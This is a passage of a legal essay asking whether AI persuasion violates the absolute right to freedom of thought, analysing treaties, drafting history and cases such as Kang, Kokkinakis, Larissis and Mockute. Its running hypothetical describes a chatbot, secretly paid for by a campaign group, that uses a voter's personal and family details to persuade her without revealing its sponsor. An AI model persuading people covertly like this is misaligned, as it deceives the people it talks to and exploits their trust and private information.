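# Does AI persuasion violate the absolute right to freedom of thought?

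## What is the right to freedom of thought, and what makes it absolute?

Freedom of thought is the human right to think without interference. It protects what goes on in a person's mind, whereas freedom of expression protects what the person says, writes and reads. The UN General Assembly proclaimed it in Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and governments later included it in two binding treaties, the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) of 1950 and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) of 1966. Lawyers generally regard it as an absolute right, which means that no public interest can justify limiting it and any interference is a violation. Freedom of expression, by contrast, is a qualified right, which a state may limit by law where this is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. There is very little case law on freedom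 of thought, and no treaty defines "thought".

Suppose a voter who opposes a tax on sugary drinks discusses it with a chatbot. Over twenty minutes, the chatbot asks about her work, her children and her father's diabetes, and uses her answers to argue for the tax. By the end, she supports it. Every fact in the conversation is true, nobody threatens her, and she can end the conversation at any time. But she doesn't know that a campaign group paid for the chatbot and instructed it to persuade people to support the tax. If this interferes with her freedom of thought, and if that right is absolute, no health benefit from the tax could justify the interference.

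Persuasion is an attempt to change what someone thinks by giving reasons, information or appeals, and the word implies no wrongdoing. Manipulation influences people by controlling or exploiting their thinking, often covertly, instead of engaging their judgment. Scholars disagree on its exact definition. Personalized persuasion adapts to data about the individual, or to a conversation with them, as the sugar-tax chatbot did.

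### The texts and the inference from them

Article 18 of the Universal Declaration, reproduced in the University of Minnesota's *Freedom of Religion and Belief*, gives everyone "the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion". The rest of the article covers only the freedom to change one's religion or belief and to manifest it in teaching, practice, worship and observance. Article 18 has no limitation clause, but Article 29 allows limits on all the rights in the Declaration, so the argument that freedom of thought is absolute has to come from the treaties.

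Article 18 of the ICCPR has four paragraphs. The first repeats the Declaration's opening formula and adds the freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief of one's choice. Utrecht University's *Article 18* points out that this paragraph omits the Declaration's explicit right to change religion. The second forbids "coercion which would impair" the freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief. The third allows limits on the "freedom to manifest one's religion or beliefs", but only if the law prescribes them and they are necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or the fundamental rights of others. The fourth protects parents' choices about religious and moral education. The first paragraph of Article 9 of the ECHR follows the Declaration almost word for word, and the second allows limits only on manifesting religion or belief. Article 9 has no separate ban on coercion.

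Neither article contains the word "absolute". Lawyers infer that the right is absolute by comparing the paragraphs within each article. The first paragraph grants a broad right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion, including the freedom to manifest a religion or belief. The limitation clause applies only to the freedom to manifest, so a state that wants to restrict thought has no provision to rely on. O'Callaghan, Cronin and colleagues (2023) set out this reasoning in *The right to freedom of thought* and call the conclusion the "dominant view" in the literature.

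The drafting record helps explain why Article 9 is silent on limits to freedom of thought. In *The right to freedom of thought under the European Convention*, Benziger (2024) reviewed the preparatory papers and found that the drafters discussed limits only in relation to the manifestation of religion or belief. A 1950 Turkish proposal would have made "these freedoms" subject to certain legislative measures, and the plural might have covered thought and conscience too, but the discussion that followed was still about manifestation.

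The clearest official statement is the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 22* (1993). The Committee is the body of eighteen experts that monitors the ICCPR, and it issues general comments to interpret the treaty's articles. Courts give these comments great weight but are not bound by them. According to the Committee, Article 18 rules out "any limitations whatsoever" on thought, conscience, or a person's choice of religion or belief. Freedom of thought covers "all matters", not only religion, and no one can compel a person to reveal their thoughts. The Committee also reads the limitation clause narrowly, so a state may not restrict even worship on grounds of national security, because the clause does not list that ground.

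General Comment 22 offers less guidance on changing people's minds. It addresses coercion but does not mention manipulation or persuasion. Its examples of coercion are threats of physical force, criminal penalties, and policies with the same intention or effect, such as restricting access to education, medical care or employment. The Committee extends this protection to holders of non-religious beliefs. But all of its examples involve penalizing people for their beliefs, and nobody penalized the voter for opposing the tax.

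The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026), which the Court's Registry prepares and which does not bind the judges, similarly describes the right to hold a belief and to change it as "absolute and unconditional". It is therefore settled doctrine that a state may not dictate beliefs. Extending the same protection to thoughts that fall short of a belief is an inference from the text, though a strong one.

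### The inner and the outer forum

Lawyers use the idea of two forums to distinguish holding a belief from manifesting it. The inner forum (*forum internum*) covers unexpressed thought, conscience, belief and opinion. The outer forum (*forum externum*) covers expressing or practising them, which states may restrict under set conditions. The voter's changing view of the tax belongs to the inner forum, while anything she posts online about it belongs to the outer forum.

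The chatbot's messages are in the outer forum too, because they are a form of expression, and freedom of expression includes a right to receive information and ideas. Persuasion is awkward for the two-forum scheme because speech in the outer forum has its effect in somebody else's inner forum. The same twenty minutes of text therefore fall under a qualified right as expression and under an absolute right where they affect the reader's thoughts.

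Roberts (2019), in *Reconceptualising the Place of the Forum Internum and Forum Externum*, challenged the prevailing view that Article 9 draws a clear line between an absolute inner forum and a qualified outer one. Roberts (2023), in *The ECtHR's General Principles Concerning ECHR Article 9*, argued that the European Court of Human Rights itself recognises a relationship between the two, because actions flow from the inner forum. If that is right, restrictions on conduct can also affect the inner forum, and the absolute part of the right is harder to separate from the qualified part than the wording of Article 9 suggests.

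Opinions, like thoughts, belong to the inner forum, and the ICCPR protects them separately. Article 19(1) gives everyone "the right to hold opinions without interference". Article 19(3) allows restrictions on freedom of expression, which Article 19(2) protects, but not on the right to hold opinions. As with freedom of thought, the Human Rights Committee infers that the right is absolute. In General Comment 22 it described both freedoms as unconditional, and in General Comment 34 of 2011, on opinion and expression, it added that the ICCPR allows no exception to the right to hold opinions and forbids any effort to coerce someone into holding or not holding one.

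The ICCPR's drafters regarded thought and opinion as close in meaning but not identical, and did not explain the difference. A common suggestion is that thinking is the process and an opinion is its result. The distinction makes little difference to the sugar-tax voter under the ICCPR, since she could plead both articles, but it could decide her case under the ECHR. The ECHR places the freedom to hold opinions in Article 10, as part of freedom of expression, and Article 10(2) lets states restrict "the exercise of these freedoms" for a long list of reasons. On its face, then, the text makes the right to hold opinions qualified and only the right to freedom of thought absolute.

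### Absolute and non-derogable

Writers on the subject often confuse absolute rights with non-derogable ones. An absolute right allows no limits in ordinary times, while a non-derogable right is one that a state may not suspend even in a public emergency. The treaties contain some rights that are absolute but derogable, and others that are non-derogable but can be limited.

Article 4 of the ICCPR lets a state suspend many of its obligations during an emergency "which threatens the life of the nation", but Article 4(2) exempts several articles, including all of Article 18. The exemption therefore covers the freedom to manifest a religion, such as through public worship, which the state may limit under Article 18(3) even outside an emergency. Because a right can be non-derogable (exempt from suspension) without being absolute, the proof that freedom of thought is absolute has to come from the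 limitation clause in Article 18(3).

The ECHR has the reverse mismatch, because Article 9 is not among the rights that Article 15(2) protects from suspension. Those are the right to life (except for deaths from lawful acts of war), the bans on torture and slavery, and the rule against punishment without law. On paper, a European state at war could suspend freedom of thought, which it may never limit in peacetime. Benziger finds this baffling and says it may have been a drafting oversight. She also gives reasons why the gap should not matter in practice. The Human Rights Committee has accepted that some rights are non-derogable even where a treaty does not list them, because suspending them would do nothing to control an emergency or would be impossible.

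The argument from impossibility is weaker than it looks because it assumes that a state cannot reach people's thoughts, and whether anyone can is in dispute. Article 15(1) of the ECHR provides a stronger argument, since it allows suspension only where the measures are consistent with the state's "other obligations under international law". A state that has also ratified the ICCPR has promised never to suspend that treaty's Article 18, so it could not use the gap in the ECHR without breaking that promise.

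The American Convention on Human Rights, the main treaty for Latin America, covers conscience and religion in Article 12 but places thought in Article 13, as part of a combined right to "freedom of thought and expression". Article 13(2) allows limits on that right. It is unclear whether those limits reach unexpressed thought, but the wording makes it much harder to argue that freedom of thought is absolute under this treaty than under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights or the European Convention on Human Rights.

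| Text | Where thought appears | What a state may limit | Suspension in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration, Article 18 | With conscience and religion | General clause in Article 29 | No provision |
| ICCPR, Article 18 | With conscience and religion | Manifesting religion or belief | Barred for the whole article |
| ECHR, Article 9 | With conscience and religion | Manifesting religion or belief | Not expressly barred |
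| American Convention, Article 13 | With expression | The combined right, under Article 13(2) | Not expressly barred |

### What the drafters wanted

The delegates René Cassin of France and Charles Malik of Lebanon did the most to get thought into the Universal Declaration. Cassin called freedom of thought "the origin of all other rights". O'Callaghan and colleagues recount that he saw an outward duty to profess a belief one does not hold as the opposite of inner freedom, and feared that such pressure would wear inner freedom away unless the protection was unconditional. In recollections excerpted in the University of Birmingham's *Freedom of religion or belief*, Malik described inward freedom as "the end and justification of all other rights", and the essence of freedom as "the right to become, not the right to be". A right to become includes a right to change one's mind, presumably with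 other people's help.

Ahmed Shaheed's *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief* (2021) gives the fullest account of the UN side of this history. Several delegates insisted that the right should extend to political, scientific and philosophical thought, drawing on sources as varied as the Enlightenment, Chinese philosophy and Soviet enthusiasm for science. The violations they had in mind were the suppression of free thinkers, scientists and dissidents. They briefly debated what "freedom of thought" covers but did not define it in the article. Some commentators believe they deliberately left the term vague so that its meaning could develop with science.

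The European drafters came closer to discussing how a person's mind could be altered. According to Benziger, their first draft protected only religious belief, practice and teaching, and thought was added when the French delegate Pierre-Henri Teitgen proposed following the Universal Declaration. In explaining the proposal, Teitgen spoke of forced confessions and of "abominable" methods of interrogation which rob a suspect "of control of his intellectual faculties". This describes one person taking control of another's thinking, and it shows that the drafters of Article 9 did not assume this was impossible. But Teitgen was talking about police interrogation, so we can't infer from his remarks how the drafters would have viewed a stranger with good arguments. The ICCPR's drafters expressly excluded "moral or intellectual persuasion" from their ban on coercion.

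### Shaheed's four attributes

Shaheed tried to fill this gap in 2021 with a report to the General Assembly on freedom of thought, which contains this history. He was then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, an independent expert appointed by the Human Rights Council to investigate and advise on that subject. A rapporteur's reports are not legally binding. Shaheed called his "the first attempt to comprehensively articulate" the right's content within the UN system, but said it did not settle what thought is. He drew on treaty law, scholarship, and consultations with governments, technology companies, neuroscientists, religious and humanist groups, and others.

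Shaheed proposed four possible attributes of the right. Their legal support is uneven.

- **Freedom not to reveal one's thoughts.** This rests directly on General Comment 22.
- **Freedom from punishment for one's thoughts.** It covers beliefs, fantasies and intentions that a person has not carried out. It applies even where the authorities have guessed the thought wrongly, which matters once software infers what people think from their data.
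- **Freedom from impermissible alteration of one's thoughts.** Shaheed divides this into coercion, direct modification of the brain without consent, and manipulation, for which he suggests several factors to weigh case by case.
- **An enabling environment for thought.** States would have to create conditions in which people can think freely, for instance through education and access to information. Shaheed concedes that nobody is certain what this would require, and reports a warning that governments could use such a duty to excuse propaganda and re-education.

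A claim about the sugar-tax chatbot would rest mainly on the third attribute, which has weaker legal support the less force is involved. Article 18(2) of the ICCPR explicitly forbids coercion, but only in matters of religion or belief, and scholars have to argue that the ban extends to thought in general. For manipulation, Shaheed cites "a growing body of legal scholarship" but no ruling. He also concedes, by using the phrase "impermissible alteration", that most alteration is permissible. He notes that parents, advertisers and governments change people's thoughts all the time, so a test is needed to identify which alterations are impermissible, and the phrase doesn't provide one.

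Shaheed asked the UN human rights system to clarify the right further, including through a new general comment. O'Callaghan and colleagues doubted whether there was any support for one.

### Why the right fell into neglect

Judges and diplomats have praised freedom of thought highly, but lawyers almost never litigate it. In 1937 Justice Cardozo of the US Supreme Court called freedom of thought and speech "the matrix, the indispensable condition, of nearly every other form of freedom". More than 100 national constitutions now recognise the right to freedom of thought in some form.

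O'Callaghan and colleagues give two explanations, which can both be true. One is that people came to see the right as symbolic. If thought is private and unobservable, a violation is difficult to picture and even harder to prove. A person whose thinking has been manipulated may not notice, so even asking the victim is unreliable. Many lawyers went further and assumed that nothing could interfere with the inner forum, so it needed no legal protection.

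The other explanation is that other rights already covered these violations. A state violates freedom of expression when it suppresses a dissident's ideas, privacy when it reads a diary, and the ban on torture when it breaks a prisoner's mind. Lawyers naturally plead these rights because each has decades of case law. Forced confessions, for example, were Teitgen's own reason for wanting freedom of thought in the ECHR, but Benziger notes that lawyers now treat such cases under the ban on torture and the right to a fair trial.

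The second explanation is better supported because it explains why even complaints that plainly involve someone's thinking are handled under other rights. It also shows where those rights fall short. The ban on torture is absolute but requires severe ill-treatment, and nobody ill-treated the voter. Privacy might cover the use of her father's diabetes, but it is a qualified right, so the campaign group's defenders could argue that public health outweighed it. Only freedom of thought would rule out that argument. This makes the right attractive to claimants, and it may also be why judges avoid applying it, since a court that finds an interference with an absolute right cannot then excuse the measure as reasonable. Benziger found no application in the Strasbourg case law with freedom of thought as its only or main claim.

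## What have international courts and committees decided?

The few international rulings on attempts to change people's minds concern prisoners, missionaries, soldiers and psychiatric patients. Most come from the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the state that loses. One comes from the UN Human Rights Committee. Its decisions on individual complaints, called views, carry authority but do not bind states as a court's judgments do.

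When the target of the persuasion brings the complaint, a ruling can establish that the attempt violated the target's rights. But in several of these cases, the complaint came from a persuader whom the state had punished. Rulings in those cases can only establish what a state may forbid, and states may forbid many things that violate nobody's rights.

### Kang and the conversion of political prisoners

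Yong-Joo Kang distributed pamphlets against South Korea's military government in the 1980s. Security agents arrested him in 1985, held him incommunicado for 36 days and, by his account, tortured him into confessing to links with North Korean intelligence. A court sentenced him to life imprisonment. In prison he came under the "ideology conversion system", which offered better treatment to inmates who gave up their political opinions. The parole rules required the examining board to check whether a prisoner had converted and, if necessary, to request a written statement of conversion. Officials classified Kang as a communist, a label he rejected. He refused to convert and spent 13 years in solitary confinement.

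In *Yong-Joo Kang v. Republic of Korea* (2003), the UN Human Rights Committee considered a South Korean prison system that it said used privileges and better chances of parole "to alter the political opinion of an inmate." It called the system coercive and found violations of freedom of thought (Article 18(1) of the ICCPR) and the right to hold opinions (Article 19(1)), both in conjunction with the ban on discrimination in Article 26. South Korea had argued that it abolished the system in 1998 and now only asked prisoners for an oath to obey the law, and that 49 prisoners had left under an amnesty without taking it. The Committee considered that the oath preserved the old system's coercive character. It also held that Kang's years in solitary confinement violated Article 10, on the humane treatment of prisoners.

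Shaheed describes *Kang* as the one possible exception to the Committee's practice of deciding freedom of thought complaints under other rights. In two other cases, the Committee found a violation of freedom of expression and then considered it unnecessary to examine freedom of thought.

Kang never changed his mind, so the violation must lie in the attempt to change it. The pressure came partly as rewards. People outside prison can usually refuse an offer and carry on as before, but a prisoner who refuses his jailers' offer stays locked up. Kang pleaded both Article 18(1) and the specific ban on coercion in Article 18(2), but the Committee relied only on Article 18(1). This supports the argument that the general right to freedom of thought protects political opinions from coercion, since Article 18(2) mentions only religion and belief.

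The reasoning is less helpful on whether the right is absolute. The Committee said that South Korea had failed to justify the system as necessary for any of the purposes that Articles 18 and 19 permit, and it described the harm as a restriction on expression and on the manifestation of belief. Lawyers analyse qualified rights this way. A state cannot justify interfering with an absolute right, as the Committee had made clear ten years earlier in General Comment 22. Perhaps the members used standard wording because South Korea would lose under either approach. They also tied both violations to discrimination, so it remains unclear whether a system that pressed every prisoner equally to adopt the government's opinions would have violated Article 18.

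### Persuading a neighbour

Greece made proselytism a crime in 1938, during the Metaxas dictatorship. The offence covered direct or indirect attempts to undermine the faith of someone of a different religion by using inducements or fraud, or by taking advantage of the person's "inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naïvety".

In March 1986 Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, and his wife called on a Mrs Kyriakaki in Crete. He read to her from a religious booklet and explained passages of scripture. Her husband, the cantor at a local Orthodox church, called the police. She later testified that the couple stayed for ten or fifteen minutes, that she would not have let them in if they had said they were Jehovah's Witnesses, and that the conversation did not influence her beliefs. The appeal court upheld Kokkinakis's conviction for proselytism, finding that he had analysed scripture so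 "skilfully" that a woman without adequate grounding in doctrine could not challenge him.

In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights found by six votes to three that Greece had violated Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The majority held that the freedom to manifest a religion includes "the right to try to convince one's neighbour", and that without this right the freedom to change one's religion would probably "remain a dead letter". On this view, persuasion is part of how people exercise their inner freedom, because they need to hear about other beliefs before they can adopt them.

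The majority then distinguished bearing witness from "improper proselytism". Its examples of the latter, taken from a 1956 World Council of Churches report, were offering material or social advantages to gain members, putting improper pressure on people in distress or need, and using violence or brainwashing. More generally, the judges said improper proselytism is incompatible with respect for others' freedom of thought, conscience and religion, but they declined to define it further. The Greek courts had merely repeated the statute, and nothing in the facts showed that Kokkinakis had used improper means.

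Those facts included an undisclosed affiliation at the door and a speaker who knew far more about the subject than his listener, and the Greek government relied on both. Since the majority didn't discuss the false pretext separately, *Kokkinakis* is weak authority for the idea that concealment is harmless. But the result would be hard to reconcile with a rule that superior skill or a hidden identity is enough by itself to make persuasion improper. The sugar-tax voter has a better argument about concealment than Mrs Kyriakaki because she never found out that she was talking to a campaign, whereas Mrs Kyriakaki soon realised that her visitors were talking about religion.

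The separate opinions deal with manipulation more directly than the judgment does. Judge Pettiti, who agreed that Greece had violated Article 9, thought the right to convert others does not cover trying to coerce a person into consenting or using "manipulative techniques". He wanted ordinary criminal law to deal with brainwashing. Judges Foighel and Loizou, dissenting, argued that teaching a religion requires openness, and that using means "intended to entrap someone and dominate his mind" fails to respect the rights of others. They believed some psychological techniques amount to coercion. Judge Valticos went further and regarded any systematic attempt to convert someone as an attack on that person's beliefs.

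Judge Martens took the opposite position. He was the only judge in the case to call freedom of thought absolute, and he concluded from this that the state should stay out of the matter. He reasoned that if people are free to change their religion, it is no concern of the state's whether somebody tries to persuade them to. In his view, a state that respects human dignity has to accept that people are in principle capable of deciding their own fate. He doubted that anyone could reliably tell intensive teaching from "spiritual coercion akin to brainwashing", and cited a 1984 study for the Dutch parliament that had found no evidence of such methods among new sects in the Netherlands. If such methods did exist, he thought they might fall under the ban on torture and inhuman treatment. His opinion shows that an absolute right can also support the persuader, if the interference people fear most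 is the state deciding which arguments they may hear.

### Officers, airmen and civilians

Five years later the Court upheld convictions under the same Greek statute. Three air force officers, all Pentecostal Christians, had tried to convert three airmen of lower rank and several civilians. One airman, Antoniadis, testified that two of the officers had drawn him into religious discussions about seven times, and that he felt obliged to take part because they were his superiors. Another, Kokkalis, counted about thirty discussions with one officer and fifty with another. The officers had at first hidden that they were not Orthodox. He said they were always polite, but their approaches bothered him.

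The third airman, Kafkas, converted. He told the appeal court that nobody had put pressure on him and that he had started the conversations himself. According to his father, however, Kafkas had earlier said that the officers used their rank and "special skills of persuasion".

In *Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that Greece was entitled to punish the officers for their approaches to all three airmen. The Court reasoned that a subordinate finds it hard to rebuff a superior or leave a conversation the superior began, so what civilians would see as "an innocuous exchange of ideas" can become harassment or an abuse of power in the armed forces. It found no evidence of threats or inducements, but it was enough that Antoniadis and Kokkalis felt some pressure because of the officers' status, "even if this pressure was not consciously applied". The penalties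 were also light, since the officers would have to serve or pay them only if they reoffended within three years.

The Court reached the opposite conclusion about the civilians, by seven votes to two. One officer had calmed a delirious man and then preached to the man's relatives and neighbours, who had just watched him do it. He and another officer also repeatedly tried to convert Mrs Zounara, whose marriage was breaking down after her husband joined their church. They told her that the devil possessed her and her children. She developed psychological problems and eventually cut off contact. The Court accepted that she had been in distress, but not that she had needed special protection or that the officers had applied improper pressure. It noted that she had approached them first and was eventually able to break with the church.

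That last inference is weak. Pressure can be improper even if people eventually escape it, and Kang held out for 13 years against a system that the Human Rights Committee still called coercive. The Court's treatment of Kafkas is also open to criticism. It deferred to the Greek judges and concluded that he "must have felt to a certain extent constrained", although he had testified otherwise. Judge van Dijk, dissenting on this point, thought that an officer should be able to rebut the presumption of undue influence. He would have given more weight to Kafkas's own testimony than to his father's hearsay.

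Still, *Larissis* is the most useful of these judgments for identifying improper persuasion. It shows that pressure can be improper without threats, rewards or even bad intent, if the relationship makes it hard for the listener to end the conversation. The chatbot had no rank over the sugar-tax voter, and she could have closed the chat at any moment, so on that test her position is closer to the civilians' than to the airmen's.

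The Court did not decide in either Greek case whether the persuaders had violated anyone's freedom of thought. It considered the targets' freedom only as one of the "rights and freedoms of others" that a state may protect under Article 9(2) by limiting the manifestation of religion. It weighed that freedom against the missionaries' freedom and asked whether the punishment was proportionate. If the Court had thought the airmen's absolute right was at stake, it could not have balanced that right against the officers' freedom, and Greece might have had a duty to stop the officers as well as permission to punish them.

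### "Mind control" without a victim

Russian courts dissolved the Moscow community of Jehovah's Witnesses, which had about ten thousand members, and banned its activities. They found, among other things, that the community had violated citizens' freedom of conscience through psychological pressure, "mind control" techniques and totalitarian discipline. In *Jehovah's Witnesses of Moscow v. Russia* (2010), the European Court held that the dissolution violated Article 9, read together with the freedom of association in Article 11.

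The judges observed that "mind control" has no generally accepted scientific definition and that the Russian courts had not supplied one. They found it "remarkable" that the Russian courts had not named a single person whose freedom of conscience the community had violated through mind control. The prosecution's experts did not appear to have interviewed anyone the community had coerced into joining. Members had testified that they chose their religion voluntarily. Several thousand Witnesses had also signed a petition asking the authorities to respect their freedom of conscience. The Moscow court had dismissed all the signatures as products of psychological pressure, a conclusion the European Court called conjecture.

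The court was right to reject that argument. If a person's insistence that she chose freely counted as proof that someone controlled her mind, no evidence could clear the accused, and a government could use the charge against any movement it disliked. But the ruling leaves a problem for people who really have been manipulated, because someone whose thinking has changed without her noticing will also say she made up her own mind.

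The European Court was equally strict about coercion. The Russian judges had accused the community of forcing families apart, and the prosecution's experts had alleged "direct psychological pressure" on families but couldn't identify anyone who had suffered it. The Court used the ordinary meaning of coercion, which is making people act against their will "by using force or intimidation to achieve compliance". This is narrower than the Human Rights Committee's approach in *Kang*, which treated privileges and parole as part of the coercion.

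However, the European Court described evidence that might have been enough to prove causation. The Moscow court had relied on six family conflicts, described by seven witnesses, five of whom belonged to a committee with an interest in the case. It had rejected a defence study of almost a thousand Witness families because the study reported no rifts. The European Court suggested comparing how often families broke up among Witnesses, followers of traditional religions and non-religious people. It said that only a significantly higher rate among Witnesses would prove that their teachings were the cause. That comparison alone would not establish causation, because people with troubled marriages may be more likely to join a new religion. But the passage suggests that judges might accept group-level evidence of an influence that no single witness can demonstrate.

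*2013 ECHR Jurisprudence on Some Sect Cult Issues* (2013), a survey by the advocacy group Human Rights Without Frontiers, concludes that brainwashing and mind control are not acceptable forms of proselytism, but notes that mind control has no agreed definition. The European Court of Human Rights has therefore condemned a kind of influence without explaining how to recognise it.

### Psychiatric hospitals and "deprogramming"

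Neringa Mockutė, a lawyer at Lithuania's Ministry of Economy, started meditating at a centre of the Osho religious movement in February 2003. That May she had an acute breakdown, and an ambulance crew took her by force to a psychiatric hospital in Vilnius, which kept her for 52 days. Staff restrained her and injected her with drugs on the first night. In her medical records, staff noted her "uncritical attitude" to the centre and recommended further "psycho-correction". She told the doctors that attending it was a personal matter. According to Mockutė, they treated her disagreement as a symptom of illness and threatened her with a diagnosis that could keep her from getting a job.

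A regional court in Vilnius found that a psychiatric hospital had held a patient unlawfully. The court also faulted the hospital for trying to change her attitude to a non-traditional religion, according to ECHRCaseLaw's *Psychiatric hospital infringed patient's right to privacy*. The appeal court saw no evidence that the hospital had restricted her religious practice. At the European Court of Human Rights, the Lithuanian government argued that the psychiatrists had wanted her to develop a critical attitude to her religion, not a negative one.

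In *Mockutė v. Lithuania* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights found violations of Article 9, and of Article 8 because the hospital had disclosed private information about Mockutė. The judges repeated that a state may not "take coercive steps" to make a person change their beliefs. They found that Mockutė had to submit to the "unyielding authority" of psychiatrists who were trying to correct her beliefs, and they cited *Larissis* on undue influence. They also stressed that she was vulnerable because she had a history of mental illness and was under the doctors' effective control.

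Of the European judgments here, *Mockutė* comes closest to finding that someone interfered with a person's inner forum by trying to change her mind. But after finding an interference, the Court asked whether it was justified, as it would for a qualified right. Mockutė had complained that the doctors pressed her to change her beliefs and that the hospital regime kept her from practising her religion. A state may sometimes restrict religious practice, and because the Court treated the two as a single interference, it did not say whether the pressure alone could ever be lawful.

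The earlier case of *Riera Blume and Others v. Spain* (1999) had offered the Court a clearer opportunity to rule on freedom of thought. Catalan police took members of a suspected sect to a hotel and handed them over to their families. They were held there for about ten days of "deprogramming", in which specialists tried to talk them out of their beliefs. The Court held that Spain had violated their right to liberty under Article 5 and that it did not need to examine Article 9 separately, so it did not decide whether the deprogramming itself was unlawful. Shaheed cites the judgment as an example of the Court avoiding the question of freedom of thought.

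The Court has also relied on other rights in more recent cases about treatment against a patient's will. 39 Essex Chambers' *Atudorei v Romania* summarises the case of a woman whose family had her admitted to a psychiatric hospital, apparently because she had joined a yoga movement. Doctors medicated her against her wishes, and the Court found that she had been deprived of her liberty under Article 5. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Spivak v. Ukraine* (2025), doctors continued coercive treatment after a court had ordered them to stop. The Registry's summary describes the treatment as retaliatory and an attempt to control the applicant's behaviour. It refers to the ban on degrading treatment and the right to an effective remedy.

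### Two general comments on manipulation

UN committees have used broader language in their general comments, which do not decide individual disputes. In General Comment 25 (1996), the Human Rights Committee interprets Article 25 of the ICCPR, on voting and taking part in public affairs. It says voters should be able to form their opinions independently, without violence, compulsion, inducement or "manipulative interference of any kind". In the same paragraph, it accepts reasonable limits on campaign spending where lavish spending would distort the democratic process.

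This phrase comes closer than any other in these sources to a ban on manipulating adults. It covers referendums as well as elections, so the sugar-tax voter could cite it if the tax were on the ballot. But the Committee did not say what makes interference manipulative, and Article 25, unlike Article 18's protection of thought, allows reasonable restrictions. The comment therefore supports rules against manipulating voters but does not show that manipulation violates an absolute right.

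The Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors a separate treaty, issued its own General Comment 25, on the digital environment, in 2021. This one addresses freedom of thought directly. Shaheed reports that it called on states to identify and ban online practices that "manipulate or interfere with" a child's freedom of thought, including automated and information filtering systems that can "affect or influence children's behaviour or emotions".

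The wording is very broad, however. Almost any video recommendation or educational game influences a child's behaviour or emotions, so states would have to decide which influences to prohibit. Shaheed also says children's brains are more plastic, which makes their thoughts easier to alter, so this reason for protecting children doesn't fully apply to adults. Neither comment is binding.

### Captivity, rank and proof

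The decisions that reached Article 18 or Article 9 compare as follows.

| Decision | Persuader and target | Could the target easily leave? | Did the target's beliefs change? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kang* | Prison authorities and a political prisoner | No | No | Violation of the target's rights |
| *Kokkinakis* | A missionary and a householder | Yes, she could ask him to go | No | State wrong to punish the persuader |
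| *Larissis*, airmen | Officers and subordinates | Not without rebuffing a superior | One of three converted | State entitled to punish the persuaders |
| *Larissis*, civilians | Officers and civilians | Yes | Mrs Zounara broke with the church | State wrong to punish the persuaders |
| *Jehovah's Witnesses of Moscow* | A religious community and its members | The state showed no coercion | Members said they had chosen freely | State wrong to ban the community |
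| *Mockutė* | Psychiatrists and a patient | No | No, she went back to meditating | Violation of the target's rights |

The outcomes track whether the target could leave more closely than what the persuader said. The persuaders lost in the cases of Kang and Mockutė, who were in custody, and of the airmen, who were under military discipline. They won when the targets were ordinary civilians, even when they had called a distressed woman possessed or got into a house on a pretext. No outcome depended on the features that make the sugar-tax conversation seem troubling: whether the message was true, how well the persuader knew the listener, and whether someone else was paying for the persuasion.

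The two targets who won under these articles had also kept their beliefs. They knew who was trying to change their minds and objected throughout, which made the pressure easy to describe to a court. Kafkas, the only person in the table whom officers are recorded as having converted, denied that anything improper had happened. The rulings therefore protect people who resist, but offer little guidance on someone who has been persuaded and sees nothing to complain about.

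The courts and committees did not decide in these cases whether hidden manipulation, without the use of force or rank, can violate the freedom of thought of an adult who is free to leave. They also did not decide how a claimant could prove such a violation, or whether the right binds a private persuader such as the campaign group. Even in *Kang* and *Mockutė*, where the state itself applied obvious pressure, neither body based its decision on the absolute nature of the right.

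## What have national courts decided?

National courts have come closer than the international bodies to addressing hidden influence on people who are free to leave, though mostly under areas of law such as data protection, free speech and product liability rather than freedom of thought. The two most useful cases are a Spanish ruling on data used to tailor political messages and a Nevada lawsuit over messages that listeners could not consciously hear.

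### Voters' opinions in Spain

In December 2018 Spain's parliament changed the electoral law to let political parties collect personal data on people's political opinions as part of their "electoral activities". EU law normally forbids the processing of such data. The rule declared the collection to be in the public interest if parties offered "adequate safeguards", which it did not describe. Its sponsors said they wanted to prevent another Cambridge Analytica, the scandal over the use of some 50 million Facebook users' data for electoral marketing. Spain's Ombudsman thought the rule would do the opposite and challenged it in March 2019. The Constitutional Court (Tribunal Constitucional) struck it down less than three months later in *STC 76/2019, de 22 de mayo de 2019* (2019).

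The Ombudsman argued that parties could take opinions people had expressed for one purpose and use them for another, and could work out a person's ideology without asking by combining data from many sources. In the Ombudsman's view, this interfered with ideological freedom, the closest equivalent to freedom of thought in the Spanish Constitution (Article 16). The Ombudsman also invoked the right to political participation, arguing that mass data processing and artificial intelligence make it possible to modify, force or divert voters' will without their noticing. But in 1999 the Constitutional Court had said that a message could force or divert voters' will only in very extreme cases, because the decision to vote is so private. The Ombudsman replied that the technology had changed a great deal in twenty years.

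The government's lawyer answered that the rule didn't require anyone to declare an opinion, and that collecting opinions was not an attempt to force anyone's will.

The judges struck the rule down without settling that dispute. They relied on the right to data protection, because parliament had not said what the collection was for, set conditions for it or laid down any safeguards. They treated ideological freedom only as a reason to be strict, since one function of data protection is to safeguard it. They considered it unnecessary to rule on the other grounds. The warnings about AI steering voters are therefore the Ombudsman's arguments, not the court's.

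Even so, the court described ideological freedom in a way that could help someone complaining of manipulation. It said this freedom includes being able to abandon or change one's political ideas at any time, and to keep silent about them, without "coercion or disturbance". The Spanish judges did not explain "disturbance", but it could mean something milder than the force or intimidation that the European Court of Human Rights required in the Moscow case.

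The ruling also shows how a claimant, here the Ombudsman, can avoid having to prove that anyone's mind changed. The court held that the lack of limits and safeguards was itself a violation because it endangered everyone whose data the parties might collect. But this protection is weaker than an absolute right. The judges said explicitly that data protection has limits, so a more carefully drafted law could allow parties to compile the same files.

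Much of the electoral law also stayed in force, because the Ombudsman had challenged only one paragraph. Another paragraph still let parties use personal data from websites and other public sources during election periods. While drafting the law, parliament had dropped a clause on campaign advertising based on profiles of individual voters. The clause would have banned such advertising on social networks unless recipients were told its purpose, who was responsible for it and how the campaign had selected them. The sugar-tax voter's main complaint is that nobody told her the purpose of the conversation or who was behind it.

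### Thought in American constitutional law

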